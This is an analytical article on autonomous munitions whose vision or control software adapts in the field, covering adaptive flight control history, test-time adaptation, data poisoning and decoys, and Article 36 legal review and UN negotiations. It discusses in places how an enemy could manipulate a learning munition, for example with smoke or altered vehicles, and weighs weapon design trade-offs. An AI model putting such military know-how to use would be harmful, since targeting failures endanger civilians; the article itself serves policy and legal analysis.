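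The number of hits lost to a countermeasure depends on how quickly a new version arrives. In a hypothetical case, an army fires 10,000 of the example munitions at a steady rate over three months. They hit 60 percent of the time in the first month, after which the enemy finds a countermeasure that cuts the rate to 20 percent. With a model frozen for life, the army gets about 3,300 hits. If a between-mission update restores the original rate after one month, it gets about 4,700. If the update takes two months, it arrives after the army has fired all the munitions. Loading a new model into a stock of 10,000 took ten crews about a month in the earlier example, so a one-month deadline would leave engineers no time to prepare the update unless the crews loaded it in batches.

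Developers could also try to anticipate the enemy's countermeasures. UNITED24 Media reports that Berlinska wants Ukrainian engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year in advance. For a vision model, that might mean adding images of cages and covers that nobody has built yet to the training set. Some guesses would be wrong, but they would do little harm compared with a failed model. Letting the munition learn in flight is a less obvious solution, since the enemy could also try to manipulate what it learns.

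### When might a frozen model last?

Some advantages last for years. In March 2024 the Ukrainian expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian drones connected to their operators by a thin glass fibre, and Ukraine copied the idea within a week, according to Molloy. More than two years later neither side could jam them, because the signal never leaves the cable. The advantage lasted because soldiers had to stop the drones physically, with hunting shotguns or nets, which is much harder than transmitting noise.

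A vision model could have a similar advantage if it relies on features that a tank can't easily give up, such as its gun, tracks and hot engine. The crew can hide all three under a cover, but the tank can't do much fighting that way. Even cages add weight and reduce mobility. However, a model that has learned to recognise a shade of green paint will fail as soon as the crew repaints the tank a different shade. Developers don't always know which kind of feature their model relies on.

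A second kind of sensor also makes deception harder. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it used two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. The example munition could carry a thermal camera next to its ordinary one. An unheated, painted plywood decoy would then look like a tank only in the ordinary camera's image.

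Designers of a munition with two sensors have to decide what it does when the sensors disagree. If it attacks only when both detect a tank, it will ignore more decoys, but an enemy can protect a real tank by fooling either sensor. If it attacks when just one detects a tank, real tanks become harder to hide, but decoys work better. The first rule makes the munition less likely to attack a tractor by mistake, and most armies would presumably choose it near civilians.

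People sometimes cite the GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, as a guided weapon that resisted jamming. Nearly 90 percent of those dropped from Ukrainian aircraft hit their targets, but Ukraine first received the bombs in November 2023 and finished its assessments in April 2024, so the figure covers less than six months of use. A ground-launched version that Ukraine used did badly from the start, partly because of jamming. How long a design stays effective can evidently depend on how an army uses it.

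Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to lose their effectiveness within a year. They had seen this happen several times, so their forecast deserves some weight, but they were also speaking to the press in the hope of getting faster upgrades from Washington. An American official told the newspaper that solutions had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no example.

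A war may also end before countermeasures make a weapon obsolete. Excalibur was still hitting more than half its targets in early 2023, so an army that needed it for only a few weeks might have been satisfied. The US military might also keep its weapons effective for longer than Ukraine could, because it has a stronger air force to destroy jammers. A short war offers less protection against decoys. During a 78-day war with NATO, the Yugoslavs made decoys from logs and plastic sheeting, which required no knowledge of NATO's software.

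An army that expects a longer war could keep a second model in reserve, trained on different images and perhaps using a different kind of network, and load it when the first begins to fail. The enemy can't capture and study a model that has never flown. But the second model might still share some of the first's weaknesses, as Faster R-CNN did with YOLO v2, so testers would have to try it against whatever had defeated the first.

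## How can a model adapt in the field, and how well has it worked?

Loading a replacement model helps only the munitions still on the ground. A munition already in the air has to cope with whatever it meets, and the strongest reason to let it adapt is that its designers will sometimes predict those conditions wrongly. Rocket engineers have made similar mistakes. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists three American rockets lost between 1994 and 1998 after engineers had modelled them incorrectly. One of them, a Conestoga, bent at a different frequency from the one in the model, and its steering system swung back and forth until it ran out of hydraulic fluid. Software that adjusted its own responses might have saved all three.

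*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes a small four-rotor drone that learned how a damaged propeller had changed its flight and adjusted the timing of its manoeuvres. A fixed controller designed for the worst case might also have kept the drone in the air, but such controllers often make a drone fly too cautiously when nothing is wrong.

The same argument applies to the example munition. A fragment could bend one of its fins, or a jammer could feed it a false position. In the second case, its navigation software might rely less on satellite signals that conflict with its motion sensors. Its recognition model might also adjust to snow that no training image contained.

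How well field adaptation works depends largely on feedback, so it has progressed much further in steering than in target recognition. A flight controller can measure within a fraction of a second whether the munition turned as commanded, but nothing on board can confirm that a vehicle identified as a tank really was one.

| Method | What changes in use | Most advanced use on the public record |
|---|---|---|
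| Adaptive flight control | Settings of the steering software | Test flights of guided bombs and missiles, research aircraft, one large NASA rocket |
| Test-time adaptation | Some parameters of a vision model | Benchmarks |
| Continual learning | Possibly all of a model's parameters | For target recognition, benchmarks |
| Memory or context | Stored information, but no parameters | Simple target tracking in guided weapons |

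### How does an adaptive controller work?

A controller's gain determines how strongly it responds to an error. If the nose is 2 degrees too low and the gain is 0.5, the controller moves the fins by 1 degree. Engineers usually calculate gains for many combinations of speed and altitude, and the software interpolates between them in flight. *Control of Flight* (Lavretsky, 2026) describes how Boeing adds an adaptive layer to this kind of conventional controller. The layer should keep the aircraft responding as designed when a control surface fails or the aerodynamics differ from the predictions.

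Indirect adaptation first estimates how the aircraft now behaves, then calculates new control settings (gains) from that estimate. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports a flight in which engineers deliberately made a test aircraft less stable in roll. Its autopilot made large errors at first, but the oscillations died down as the software updated its model of the aircraft. Direct adaptation skips the estimate and uses only the error to adjust the control settings. Fisher and Ridgely (2020), in *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles*, focus on direct adaptation because missiles have to respond quickly.

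A one-dimensional example shows how direct adaptation works. Let x be the munition's turn rate, x_m the turn rate it should have, and e = x − x_m the error. Damage adds an unwanted effect θ\*φ(x), where engineers know the form φ but not the size θ\*. The controller subtracts its current estimate of that effect, θ̂φ(x), so the error changes as follows:

de/dt = −a e + (θ\* − θ̂) φ(x)

The positive number a describes how quickly the conventional controller removes errors. The adaptive layer updates its estimate with a learning rate g:

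dθ̂/dt = g φ(x) e

If the munition turns too fast and φ is positive, the estimate rises and the controller pushes back harder. To prove that this is stable, engineers combine both kinds of error into one quantity:

V = e² + (θ\* − θ̂)²/g

Substituting the two equations gives dV/dt = −2a e², which is never positive, so V can't grow. If φ is bounded, the turn-rate error tends to zero.

The proof assumes that θ\* stays constant, that φ has the right form and that the fins respond instantly without reaching their limits. It also doesn't show that the estimate θ̂ reaches the true value. That requires the munition to manoeuvre enough to distinguish one possible value from another, a condition called persistent excitation. Nguyen, in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, allows for some error in φ, but can then prove only that the tracking error stays within bounds.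 Nguyen also warns that a high learning rate can cause rapid oscillations.

Several of these assumptions hold less well for missiles. According to Fisher and Ridgely, a missile's fin motors lag behind commands, and its aerodynamics can change within seconds as it passes through the speed of sound. A missile with tail fins also starts a turn by moving slightly the wrong way, because the tail has to push down before the nose can rise. An adaptive controller could wrongly treat that movement as an error and try to correct it.

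### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 research flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, while the other two had controllers with fixed gains. Pilots generally rated the adaptive controller as good as or better than the others, especially during re-entry, according to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*.

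The MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could, because high gains made the plane respond quickly. Gains that are too high cause oscillations, so the controller measured its own output at frequencies around 0.5 hertz, where trouble was likely to appear:

y = |filtered output| − threshold

It lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. No stability proof supported this rule.

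On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded pilot Michael Adams's control of the plane. It drifted off its heading, peaked at 266,000 feet and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the plane was then upside down in a steep dive. The MH-96 began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The plane broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

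On this account, the adaptive controller removed the last chance of surviving the accident, though it didn't start it. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings from the crash, so they worked from radio transcripts and a simulation. They assumed the disturbance had cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80 percent. Their simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the pilot's recovery from the spin.

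They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated plane completed its flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated failure seems too little evidence for that claim, particularly as the new controller's design already allowed for a loss of control effectiveness.

### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA and Boeing tested neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter between 1999 and 2009. The first flights used networks that engineers had trained in advance. During flights from 2003, a network updated its estimates of the aircraft's behaviour, but the controls did not make full use of those estimates, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026). In 2006 NASA let networks adjust the control commands directly, and these networks updated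 their parameters up to 80 times a second.

In one series of tests, software held one of the two movable tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings:

| Condition | Pilot A | Pilot B |
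|---|---|---|
| No failure | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Jammed tail, no learning | 5 to 6 on the first attempt, then 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Jammed tail, with learning | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4, but 7 for precise roll control in two of three tests |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found "no consistent improvement" from the learning. The learning generally improved the pitch response, but pilot B began to rock the aircraft from side to side while trying to correct it. Pilot A's ratings also improved with practice when the learning was off, so the pilot had adapted too.

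The engineers traced the rocking largely to one weight, which had grown during the flight and fed roll movements into the pitch control. A change in a second weight could have cancelled the effect, but that weight hardly changed because the engineers had set the networks to ignore small errors, and the roll errors fell below the threshold. With a lower threshold, the networks might have reacted to the rocking, but they would also have adapted to more of the small errors that occur in ordinary flying.

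Another test made the aircraft less stable in pitch. One measure of stability is the phase margin, the extra delay, expressed as an angle, that a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that at one setting the margin was 17.4 degrees without learning and 46.3 degrees with it.

But the weights never clearly settled. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, they changed again, one of them reached its limit, and another stability margin shrank. To calculate the margins, Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average values, so the 46.3 degrees applies to a fixed approximation of a controller that was still changing.

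The aircraft also had protection that a munition would lack. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that the pilots could switch off the experimental system in three ways. A munition could carry the aircraft's other safeguard, a limiter that allowed small, fast corrections and large, slow ones but disconnected the system if a network's commands moved too far too quickly.

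Engineers later changed the networks' inputs and learning rules, and Emami and colleagues report much better results by 2009. In its next project, NASA looked for simpler adaptive controllers that were easier to verify.

### A rocket with one adjustable number

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, has an adaptive controller with much less freedom. It leaves the conventional controller in place and multiplies that controller's command on each axis by a number, k. The software raises k when the rocket responds too slowly, lowers it when rapid oscillations appear, and otherwise lets it return to 1. In an early version, k had to stay between 0.5 and 2. Testers can check how the rocket behaves at both limits, which makes this a nearly pure example of bounded adaptation.

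In 2013 engineers tested the algorithm on an F/A-18 fighter, which imitated the rocket's movements on 95 trajectories. They then spent two years on a separate study of its stability, which led them to change the algorithm. In simulations the adaptive part added an average of 5 decibels of gain margin, so the rocket could tolerate an error in its control gain about 1.8 times larger than before. VanZwieten and colleagues put the time from initial design to first flight at about 11 years.

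On that flight, in November 2022, k mostly stayed within 10 percent of 1. The engineers wanted this, since the rocket behaved much as they had predicted, but it means the flight barely tested the adaptation. The evidence that the adaptation would save a rocket in serious trouble still comes from simulations and the fighter.

### Guided bombs and missiles

Adaptive control has also been used on weapons. NASA's Nguyen writes that the US Air Force and Boeing completed "numerous flight tests" of direct adaptive control on the JDAM guided bomb. A course outline by Boeing engineers Wise and Lavretsky lists methods used on two sizes of JDAM and on a laser-guided version. Neither account gives hit rates or compares bombs with and without adaptation, so it is hard to say how much adaptation helped.

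Fisher and Ridgely, of the missile maker Raytheon, give more detail about tests on an unnamed weapon. Engineers deliberately designed its controller for the wrong airframe, with the aerodynamic forces centred further back than they were. On some flights the missile flew a programmed series of manoeuvres, first without adaptation and then with it. On others it was guided and its software adapted throughout. The software learned the values accurately when the missile manoeuvred enough.

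A guided missile may fly almost straight for most of its flight, giving the software little to learn from until the final turn. Fisher and Ridgely therefore used high learning rates on the guided flights, despite the risk of oscillation. In simulations of one fast weapon, the adaptive controller stayed stable in every run, while the conventional one became unstable in some.

Manufacturers want adaptation partly because they hope it will reduce the cost of testing. Fisher and Ridgely want less testing before production, and Lavretsky states in a presentation that more testing and wind-tunnel work "Is Not the Answer" to unknown aerodynamics. They have a point, since no wind tunnel can reproduce every kind of damage. But the rocket's history suggests that some of the savings would be spent on testing the adaptive software. Nguyen calls the lack of accepted methods for verifying such software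 a major hurdle.

All these controllers change only how a weapon flies. Adaptive steering might still get a JDAM with a bent fin to its coordinates, but it can't correct wrong coordinates. It also wouldn't help the example munition tell a tank from a tractor.

### Can a vision model adjust without labels?

Test-time adaptation changes a vision model while it is in use, using only the new, unlabelled images. The simplest methods update the averages that the model uses to rescale its internal signals. For example, snow makes an image brighter, and recalculating the averages can bring the signals back to their usual range.

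A well-known method called Tent goes further. It repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. In every normalisation layer, the software calculates the average μ and spread σ of each signal z across the batch. It rescales the signal to s(z − μ)/σ + b, where s and b are adjustable parameters.
2. The model assigns each image a probability p for every possible label.
3. The software measures the model's uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p.
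4. It changes s and b slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, and leaves all the other parameters fixed.

The method relies on the observation that models tend to be more accurate when they are more confident. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced Tent in 2021 and tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Tent mislabeled 44.0 percent of the images, compared with 49.9 percent for a method that only recalculated the averages.

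But entropy measures confidence, not accuracy. Suppose the example munition's model gives a tractor a 60 percent probability of being an armoured vehicle and a 40 percent probability of being a farm vehicle. The entropy is 0.67, and it would fall to 0.33 if either label's probability rose to 90 percent. Since the model already leans towards the wrong label, Tent will tend to strengthen the mistake.

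In the extreme case, the model gives every image the same label with complete confidence. The entropy is then zero, the lowest possible value, but the model is useless. Niu and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of adaptation could cause such a collapse, and they designed a more stable method called SAR.

They also proposed harder tests. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls a scenario "mild" when each batch contains one type of corruption and a random mix of objects. The "wild" scenario includes batches in which some objects are much more common than others, images that arrive one at a time, and several corruptions together. The munition would face wild conditions for most of its flight. It might capture only nearly identical images of wet fields for ten minutes before a vehicle appears.

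*ADVMEM* (2025) makes the benchmarks more like real video by using images of objects followed over time, so that each image resembles the one before it. It reports that existing methods have limitations on such sequences. *Tempora* (2026) measures the effect of the delay caused by the extra calculation. In more than 750 evaluations with time limits, the best methods were often different from those that did best without time pressure. Sometimes the gain in accuracy did not justify the delay.

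A weapon keeps moving during that delay. A missile flying at 300 metres per second travels 30 metres between results if its computer processes ten images a second. If adaptation doubles the work for each image, the missile travels 60 metres between results. A slower munition has more time, but its cheap chip may also take longer to process each image.

There appears to be no public record of a weapon that uses test-time adaptation to recognise targets. Standard Tent adjusts only a small set of parameters but doesn't limit how far they can move, so it isn't bounded adaptation.

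### What could a weapon learn from its own flights?

Continual learning is a more ambitious method in which a model keeps training on new examples to add new abilities, such as recognising a new type of tank, without losing the old ones. Neural networks are bad at this because the same parameters support many abilities.

A toy model with one parameter, θ, illustrates catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data undoes what a model learned earlier. Suppose its error is (θ − 1)² on summer images and (θ + 1)² on winter images. Training on summer images moves θ to 1, where the summer error is zero. Further training on winter images alone moves θ to −1 and raises the summer error to 4. Training on both seasons together would give θ = 0 and an error of 1 on each.

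A real network has millions of parameters and can often handle both seasons well, but only if its training preserves the old ability. Mixing old images with the new ones can reduce forgetting, but storing the old images takes up space on the weapon. Penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks can also reduce forgetting, but it makes new things harder to learn.

The lack of correct answers to learn from is a worse problem for the example munition. In 20 minutes, a flight controller updating at the F-15's rate would get 96,000 measurements of its own error, while the recognition model would get none. The recognition model could train on its own confident detections as if they were correct, but if 4 of 20 were tractors, it would be training on four tractors labelled as tanks. This could happen even if no enemy tried to manipulate its training.

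The munition has one partial substitute for a label, which is a closer view of the same vehicle. A vehicle that is a blur at 800 metres may be easy to recognise at 100 metres, so the software could use the later images to label the earlier ones. This might help a munition that passes over many vehicles before it attacks. If it dives on the first vehicle it finds, the closer view comes only seconds before the explosion, too late for this munition or any other to use.

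A reusable drone could keep what it learned, but it would be learning from skewed data. It might get feedback on whether the vehicles it attacked were tanks, but rarely on the tanks it didn't attack. Analysts could correct this by labelling its recordings after it lands, though people would then be retraining the model between flights.

### Why fixed parameters do not mean fixed behaviour

A frozen model can still respond differently to the same image on two occasions. This happens when its output also depends on stored information, h, from earlier in the flight:

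y = f(x, h; θ)

The parameters θ stay the same, but h changes with every image. Even a simple target tracker works this way, using a vehicle's last position to predict where to look next. Language models do something similar on a larger scale. The same frozen model can translate or summarise a sentence, depending on the instructions and examples in its context, which is the text it has been given so far.

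Suppose the example munition attacks when a running score passes 0.8. The software averages the previous running score with the model's score for each new image, so that a single bad image has less effect. The model gives a tractor 0.7. If the munition has been flying over empty fields and the running score is 0.1, the score rises to 0.4 and the munition doesn't attack. If it has just passed a tank and the running score is 0.95, the score falls only to 0.825 and the munition attacks the tractor.

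No parameter has changed, and a tester who showed the model the tractor on its own would see a score safely below the threshold. To find the fault, testers have to use sequences of images, and there are many more sequences than single images. With only five kinds of scene and a memory of the last four images, each new image could follow 625 different sequences.

Memory is often worth this trouble, because several views of a vehicle are more informative than one. *ADVMEM* adds a memory to existing adaptation methods to make them more stable. Designers can make memory easier to test than open-ended learning by starting every flight with the same stored information and limiting how long the software keeps what it stores. In the tractor example, the software could clear the running score whenever it starts to examine a new vehicle. But it would have to recognise that the vehicle is new, which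 is difficult if the tank drives behind some trees and the tractor comes out the other side.

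## Why do many object to weapons that learn in the field?

Designers can reset a munition's memory before every flight, but open-ended onboard learning is meant to turn the weapon into something the testers did not examine. Critics object to such learning on legal, military and moral grounds. Some of their objections also apply to frozen models, and some are much weaker when designers narrowly limit what can change.

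### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Most states have a treaty duty to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

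When lawyers review a rifle or an ordinary shell, they mostly examine the weapon itself. American reviewers ask whether its design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A soldier decides what to shoot at. The example munition chooses its own targets, so reviewers also have to judge whether it distinguishes lawful targets from unlawful ones well enough. Lawyers have not agreed on the standard it must meet. Some want it to do at least as well as a trained human operator, while others would base the required reliability on the consequences of a failure.

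Under any standard, reviewers rely on test results, which no longer apply once the model changes. To approve a weapon with open-ended learning in advance, they would have to predict what it might encounter, how its software would respond, and whether every resulting model would still attack only lawful targets. That is probably impossible for all but the most tightly limited systems.

A common answer is for lawyers to approve the starting model for a limited set of uses and keep reviewing what it learns after fielding. Because Article 36 requires the check to come first, each review would have to cover the current model and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. Otherwise, a drone reviewed once a month could learn something unlawful on the second day and act on it for four weeks. The greater the legal risk from new behaviour, the tighter the limits on learning or the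 more frequent the reviews would have to be. The example munition will never have a second review, so its first would have to cover everything it could learn in 20 minutes.

Some learning carries little legal risk. Suppose a weapon whose fixed task is to find and shoot targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle. It does the same job better, and a lawyer has little reason to review it again. If it instead learns to engage targets closer to civilians because it hits more often there, its task is still the same, but civilians are in more danger. The state would have to ask again whether it was taking all feasible precautions. A weapon that learns can therefore avoid a new review only if its task stays fixed and the risk of unlawful attacks stays no higher than the reviewers accepted.

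That rule is sensible but hard to apply in flight. A munition that begins to classify tractors as targets still has the goal of attacking armoured vehicles. Its software would have to detect that its criteria for identifying armoured vehicles had become more dangerous, and software that could do this could presumably have distinguished the tractor from an armoured vehicle already.

Designers could permit only changes that make the weapon more cautious. If the munition attacks when an object's score passes 0.8, the software might raise that threshold to 0.9 in poor light but never lower it below 0.8. This works as long as the model keeps scoring the same objects the same way. If the model is also learning, a tractor that used to score 0.7 might score 0.95 and pass even the higher threshold.

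Buchan doubts that Article 36 requires continuous review, though Australia plans to extend legal reviews of autonomous weapons through their time in service. On Buchan's reading, a modified weapon counts as new only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify, but letting defensive cyber software pursue attackers into their own networks would. This test is easy to apply when a person makes the change, because that person can describe it to a lawyer. If the weapon learns onboard, its owner would have to keep inspecting it for material changes, which would take most of the effort that Buchan's reading was meant to avoid.

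Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse in other conditions. Its reviewers could give commanders a checklist of those conditions. But if the vehicle kept learning, it might improve on mud and get worse on firm ground, and the checklist would then be wrong. When technical experts cannot show that a system is predictable, Buchan wants reviewers to restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or refuse approval. The example munition cannot be kept under direct human control throughout.

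Between-mission updates also create legal work, which may have to be done quickly. At a US symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, argues that armies may need to respond to such tricks within hours. Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office has to review the weapon again. The officers call that office a single point of failure. They suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, or approving a base system centrally and letting lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. They do not settle when retraining on new enemy tactics should require a new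 review.

Buchan is less confident about reviews in the field, because commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to judge AI. The two views are compatible if headquarters judges the learning method and sets the tests in advance. A unit lawyer could then confirm that a model retrained on tyre-covered tanks had passed those tests, which takes much less expertise. An army can shorten the delay by hiring more lawyers, but no lawyer will be there to review what a model learns inside a munition.

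### What could an enemy teach it?

The enemy controls much of what a munition's camera records, including tanks, nets, smoke and decoys, and can therefore influence what a model learns from those images. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of training examples data poisoning. In laboratory experiments, corrupting a small share of the examples has sometimes changed a model's answers. There appears to be no public case of anyone poisoning a weapon's training data in combat, but hardly any weapons are known to learn their targets in use.

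Frozen models are also open to deception. In Buchan's example, someone alters a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. A frozen model with no memory makes that mistake only while the altered bus is in view, but a model that learns in the field could learn a false lesson from it and misidentify the next bus, which nobody has altered.

A single adjustable setting shows how quickly this could happen. Let m be the image brightness that the munition treats as normal, and x the brightness of the newest image. After each image, the software updates m:

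new m = (1 − r)m + rx

If the enemy can hold x at a misleading value, then after n images m has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − r)^n of the way to that value. With r = 0.01 and ten images a second, m moves 63 percent of the way in ten seconds and 95 percent in 30. The enemy could do this with half a minute of thick smoke, without knowing the model's parameters, and smoke from a burning field could do it by accident.

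A frozen model stays the same while the enemy studies it, so defenders of onboard learning can argue that a captured munition would reveal less about the others if each one changed in flight. The argument has some merit, but a captured munition also contains the learning software, which enemy engineers can run. The model also changes in response to what the enemy shows it rather than at random.

An army can get much of the benefit of field learning by updating the model between missions. Analysts can compare recordings from different places and days, discard suspicious ones and test the new version on a separate set of images. The enemy can still put decoys in front of reconnaissance drones, and hackers may attack a system during development. But analysts have days to catch misleading images, while a munition that learns in the field may have only seconds to filter them out. If a fleet of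 drones automatically shared what each one learned, deceiving one drone could mislead the whole fleet before any analyst checked the data.

### Copies that stop being identical

Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which requires a fair idea of what the weapon will do. The results of earlier strikes help predict how an identical munition will behave, but one reusable drone's record is a poor guide to another that has learned separately.

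Reviewing a fleet of such drones would also be slow. If a team needs half a day to examine each drone, 1,000 drones would take 500 working days, and the first ones would have changed again long before the team finished.

One advantage of divergence is that munitions that have learned different things are less likely to share a blind spot. An army could get some of that variety more safely by testing several different frozen models and distributing them across its stock.

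To replay an accident involving a learning model, investigators need the model's parameters as they stood at the moment of the attack. For a reusable drone, this mostly requires good record-keeping. Five million parameters at two bytes each take up 10 megabytes, so saving a copy every minute of a 20-minute flight requires 200 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The owner could also return every drone to a common version each night. The example munition usually destroys its record when it explodes, and unused copies from the depot would not show what it had learned.

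Critics also worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for harm the weapon causes. The developer could argue that the model behaved properly on delivery, and the commander that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The usual reply is that the people who chose to field and launch the weapon are answerable for that choice. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group.

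This reply works better for states than for individuals. A state can owe compensation even if none of its officials meant any harm, but a prosecutor in a war crimes trial usually has to prove what the accused intended or knew. A frozen model may surprise everyone just as much the first time it attacks a tractor. But any commander who has seen the report of that attack and still launches the same version over farmland knows about the fault. If every weapon has learned something different, each commander can plausibly claim to have been surprised.

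### Are frozen models any more predictable?

A frozen model trained only on summer images also gives uncertain results in snow, so anyone who objects to onboard learning solely because its results are uncertain should object to that use too.

Test results for a frozen model hold for every munition that carries that version. An open-ended learner, however, might recognise a new kind of cage today and miss it tomorrow, so it can behave unexpectedly even in conditions where it has already passed its tests.

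But learning can sometimes make a weapon's effects more predictable. If a munition's fin is bent, it might land almost anywhere with fixed steering, but it might still reach the point its crew selected if it can adjust its steering. Its impact would be more predictable even though its control settings would be less so, and only the impact affects civilians. This argument is much weaker for target recognition, where the munition cannot measure its own error and learn from it.

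### The comparison with soldiers

Soldiers also change with experience, draw false lessons and fall for tricks. Armies do not retest them after every patrol, and some people ask why a machine should have to meet a stricter standard.

Part of the reason is that soldiers learn among other people. Comrades may notice that a soldier has begun to treat every farmer as a threat, and an officer can correct that soldier or send them home. Soldiers can explain afterwards what they thought they saw, and a court can punish them. The law reflects this difference between soldiers and weapons. It imposes duties on states and people, and Article 36 requires states to review weapons but does not require them to review recruits.

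The comparison with a soldier is fairest for a reusable drone that returns to its crew every evening. The crew can inspect what it has learned, reverse a bad change or keep it on the ground. The example munition works alone and is used only once. Even a soldier alone without a radio can understand the purpose of an order and decide not to shoot, and that matters more than the ability to learn.

### What do narrow limits change?

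With bounded adaptation, munitions can still differ from one another and the enemy can still influence them, but people limit the size of both effects beforehand.

| Objection | What remains with any onboard change | What tested limits avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Lawyers must assess a range of behaviour | Predicting models outside that range |
| Manipulation | The enemy affects the sensor readings | Changes beyond the limits |
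| Divergence | Two munitions may respond differently to one vehicle | Differences that keep growing, if settings reset before each flight |
| Responsibility | Investigators may not know the settings at impact | The excuse that nobody could know which settings were possible |

Suppose designers let the brightness setting, m, move only a fifth of the way to the enemy's misleading value. Smoke would push m to that limit in about 22 images, or just over two seconds, so the limit would hardly delay the enemy. But designers would know in advance the worst value m could reach, and testers could hold m there to see whether the munition still rejects tractors.

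Investigators benefit too. If the munition had two adjustable settings, they could divide each range into 20 steps and replay an attack with all 400 combinations. They could then find out whether any combination would have produced the mistake, though they might not learn which one was in force.

Fixed limits don't prevent every failure. A control setting that swings rapidly between two values can make a weapon unstable even if each value is safe when held constant, so testers also have to examine how fast the settings change. The limits also have to restrict the right thing. Capping the size of each adjustment to a recognition model isn't enough, because twenty small adjustments could together make it mistake a tractor for a tank.

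### What have governments and campaigners proposed?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that these are one of two categories the ICRC wants to prohibit, and that it is not seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons. Because the test is unpredictability rather than learning, the ban could rule out a frozen model in unfamiliar conditions and permit a munition that adjusts its fins.

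The ICRC notes in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It fears that AI in targeting, among other trends, could erode those limits.

The UN group's December 2025 draft addressed learning directly in its clause against significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention. Another provision said that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The draft did not specify whether this includes changes the weapon makes to itself. If it does, open-ended learning about targets would need a legal review in mid-flight, which would effectively ban such learning in any weapon without a communications link.

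UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions of the group's draft from June, July and September 2026. The July version would have banned using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also would have required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability would be difficult for a munition that destroys its own records, whether or not it learns.

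It is less clear what happened to the clause on machine learning. The December draft listed five measures for human control, but the ICRC refers to four in the July version. The ICRC complains that the drafters dropped a restriction on targets, which had been part of the fifth measure. This suggests that the learning clause survived until July, but doesn't prove it.

The ICRC wants to restore the restriction that would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can become a legitimate target while it carries troops, then lose that status before the weapon strikes. The restriction would also rule out one tempting use of onboard learning. A drone might learn from a week of observation that buses near the front carry soldiers, but that could stop being true within an hour.

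The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. They did not all agree on what the text requires. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said for the record that references to human control and judgment create no new legal standards, and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

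The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, asked the group in *Box IV* (2026) to make the draft's provisions on legal review and testing binding. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

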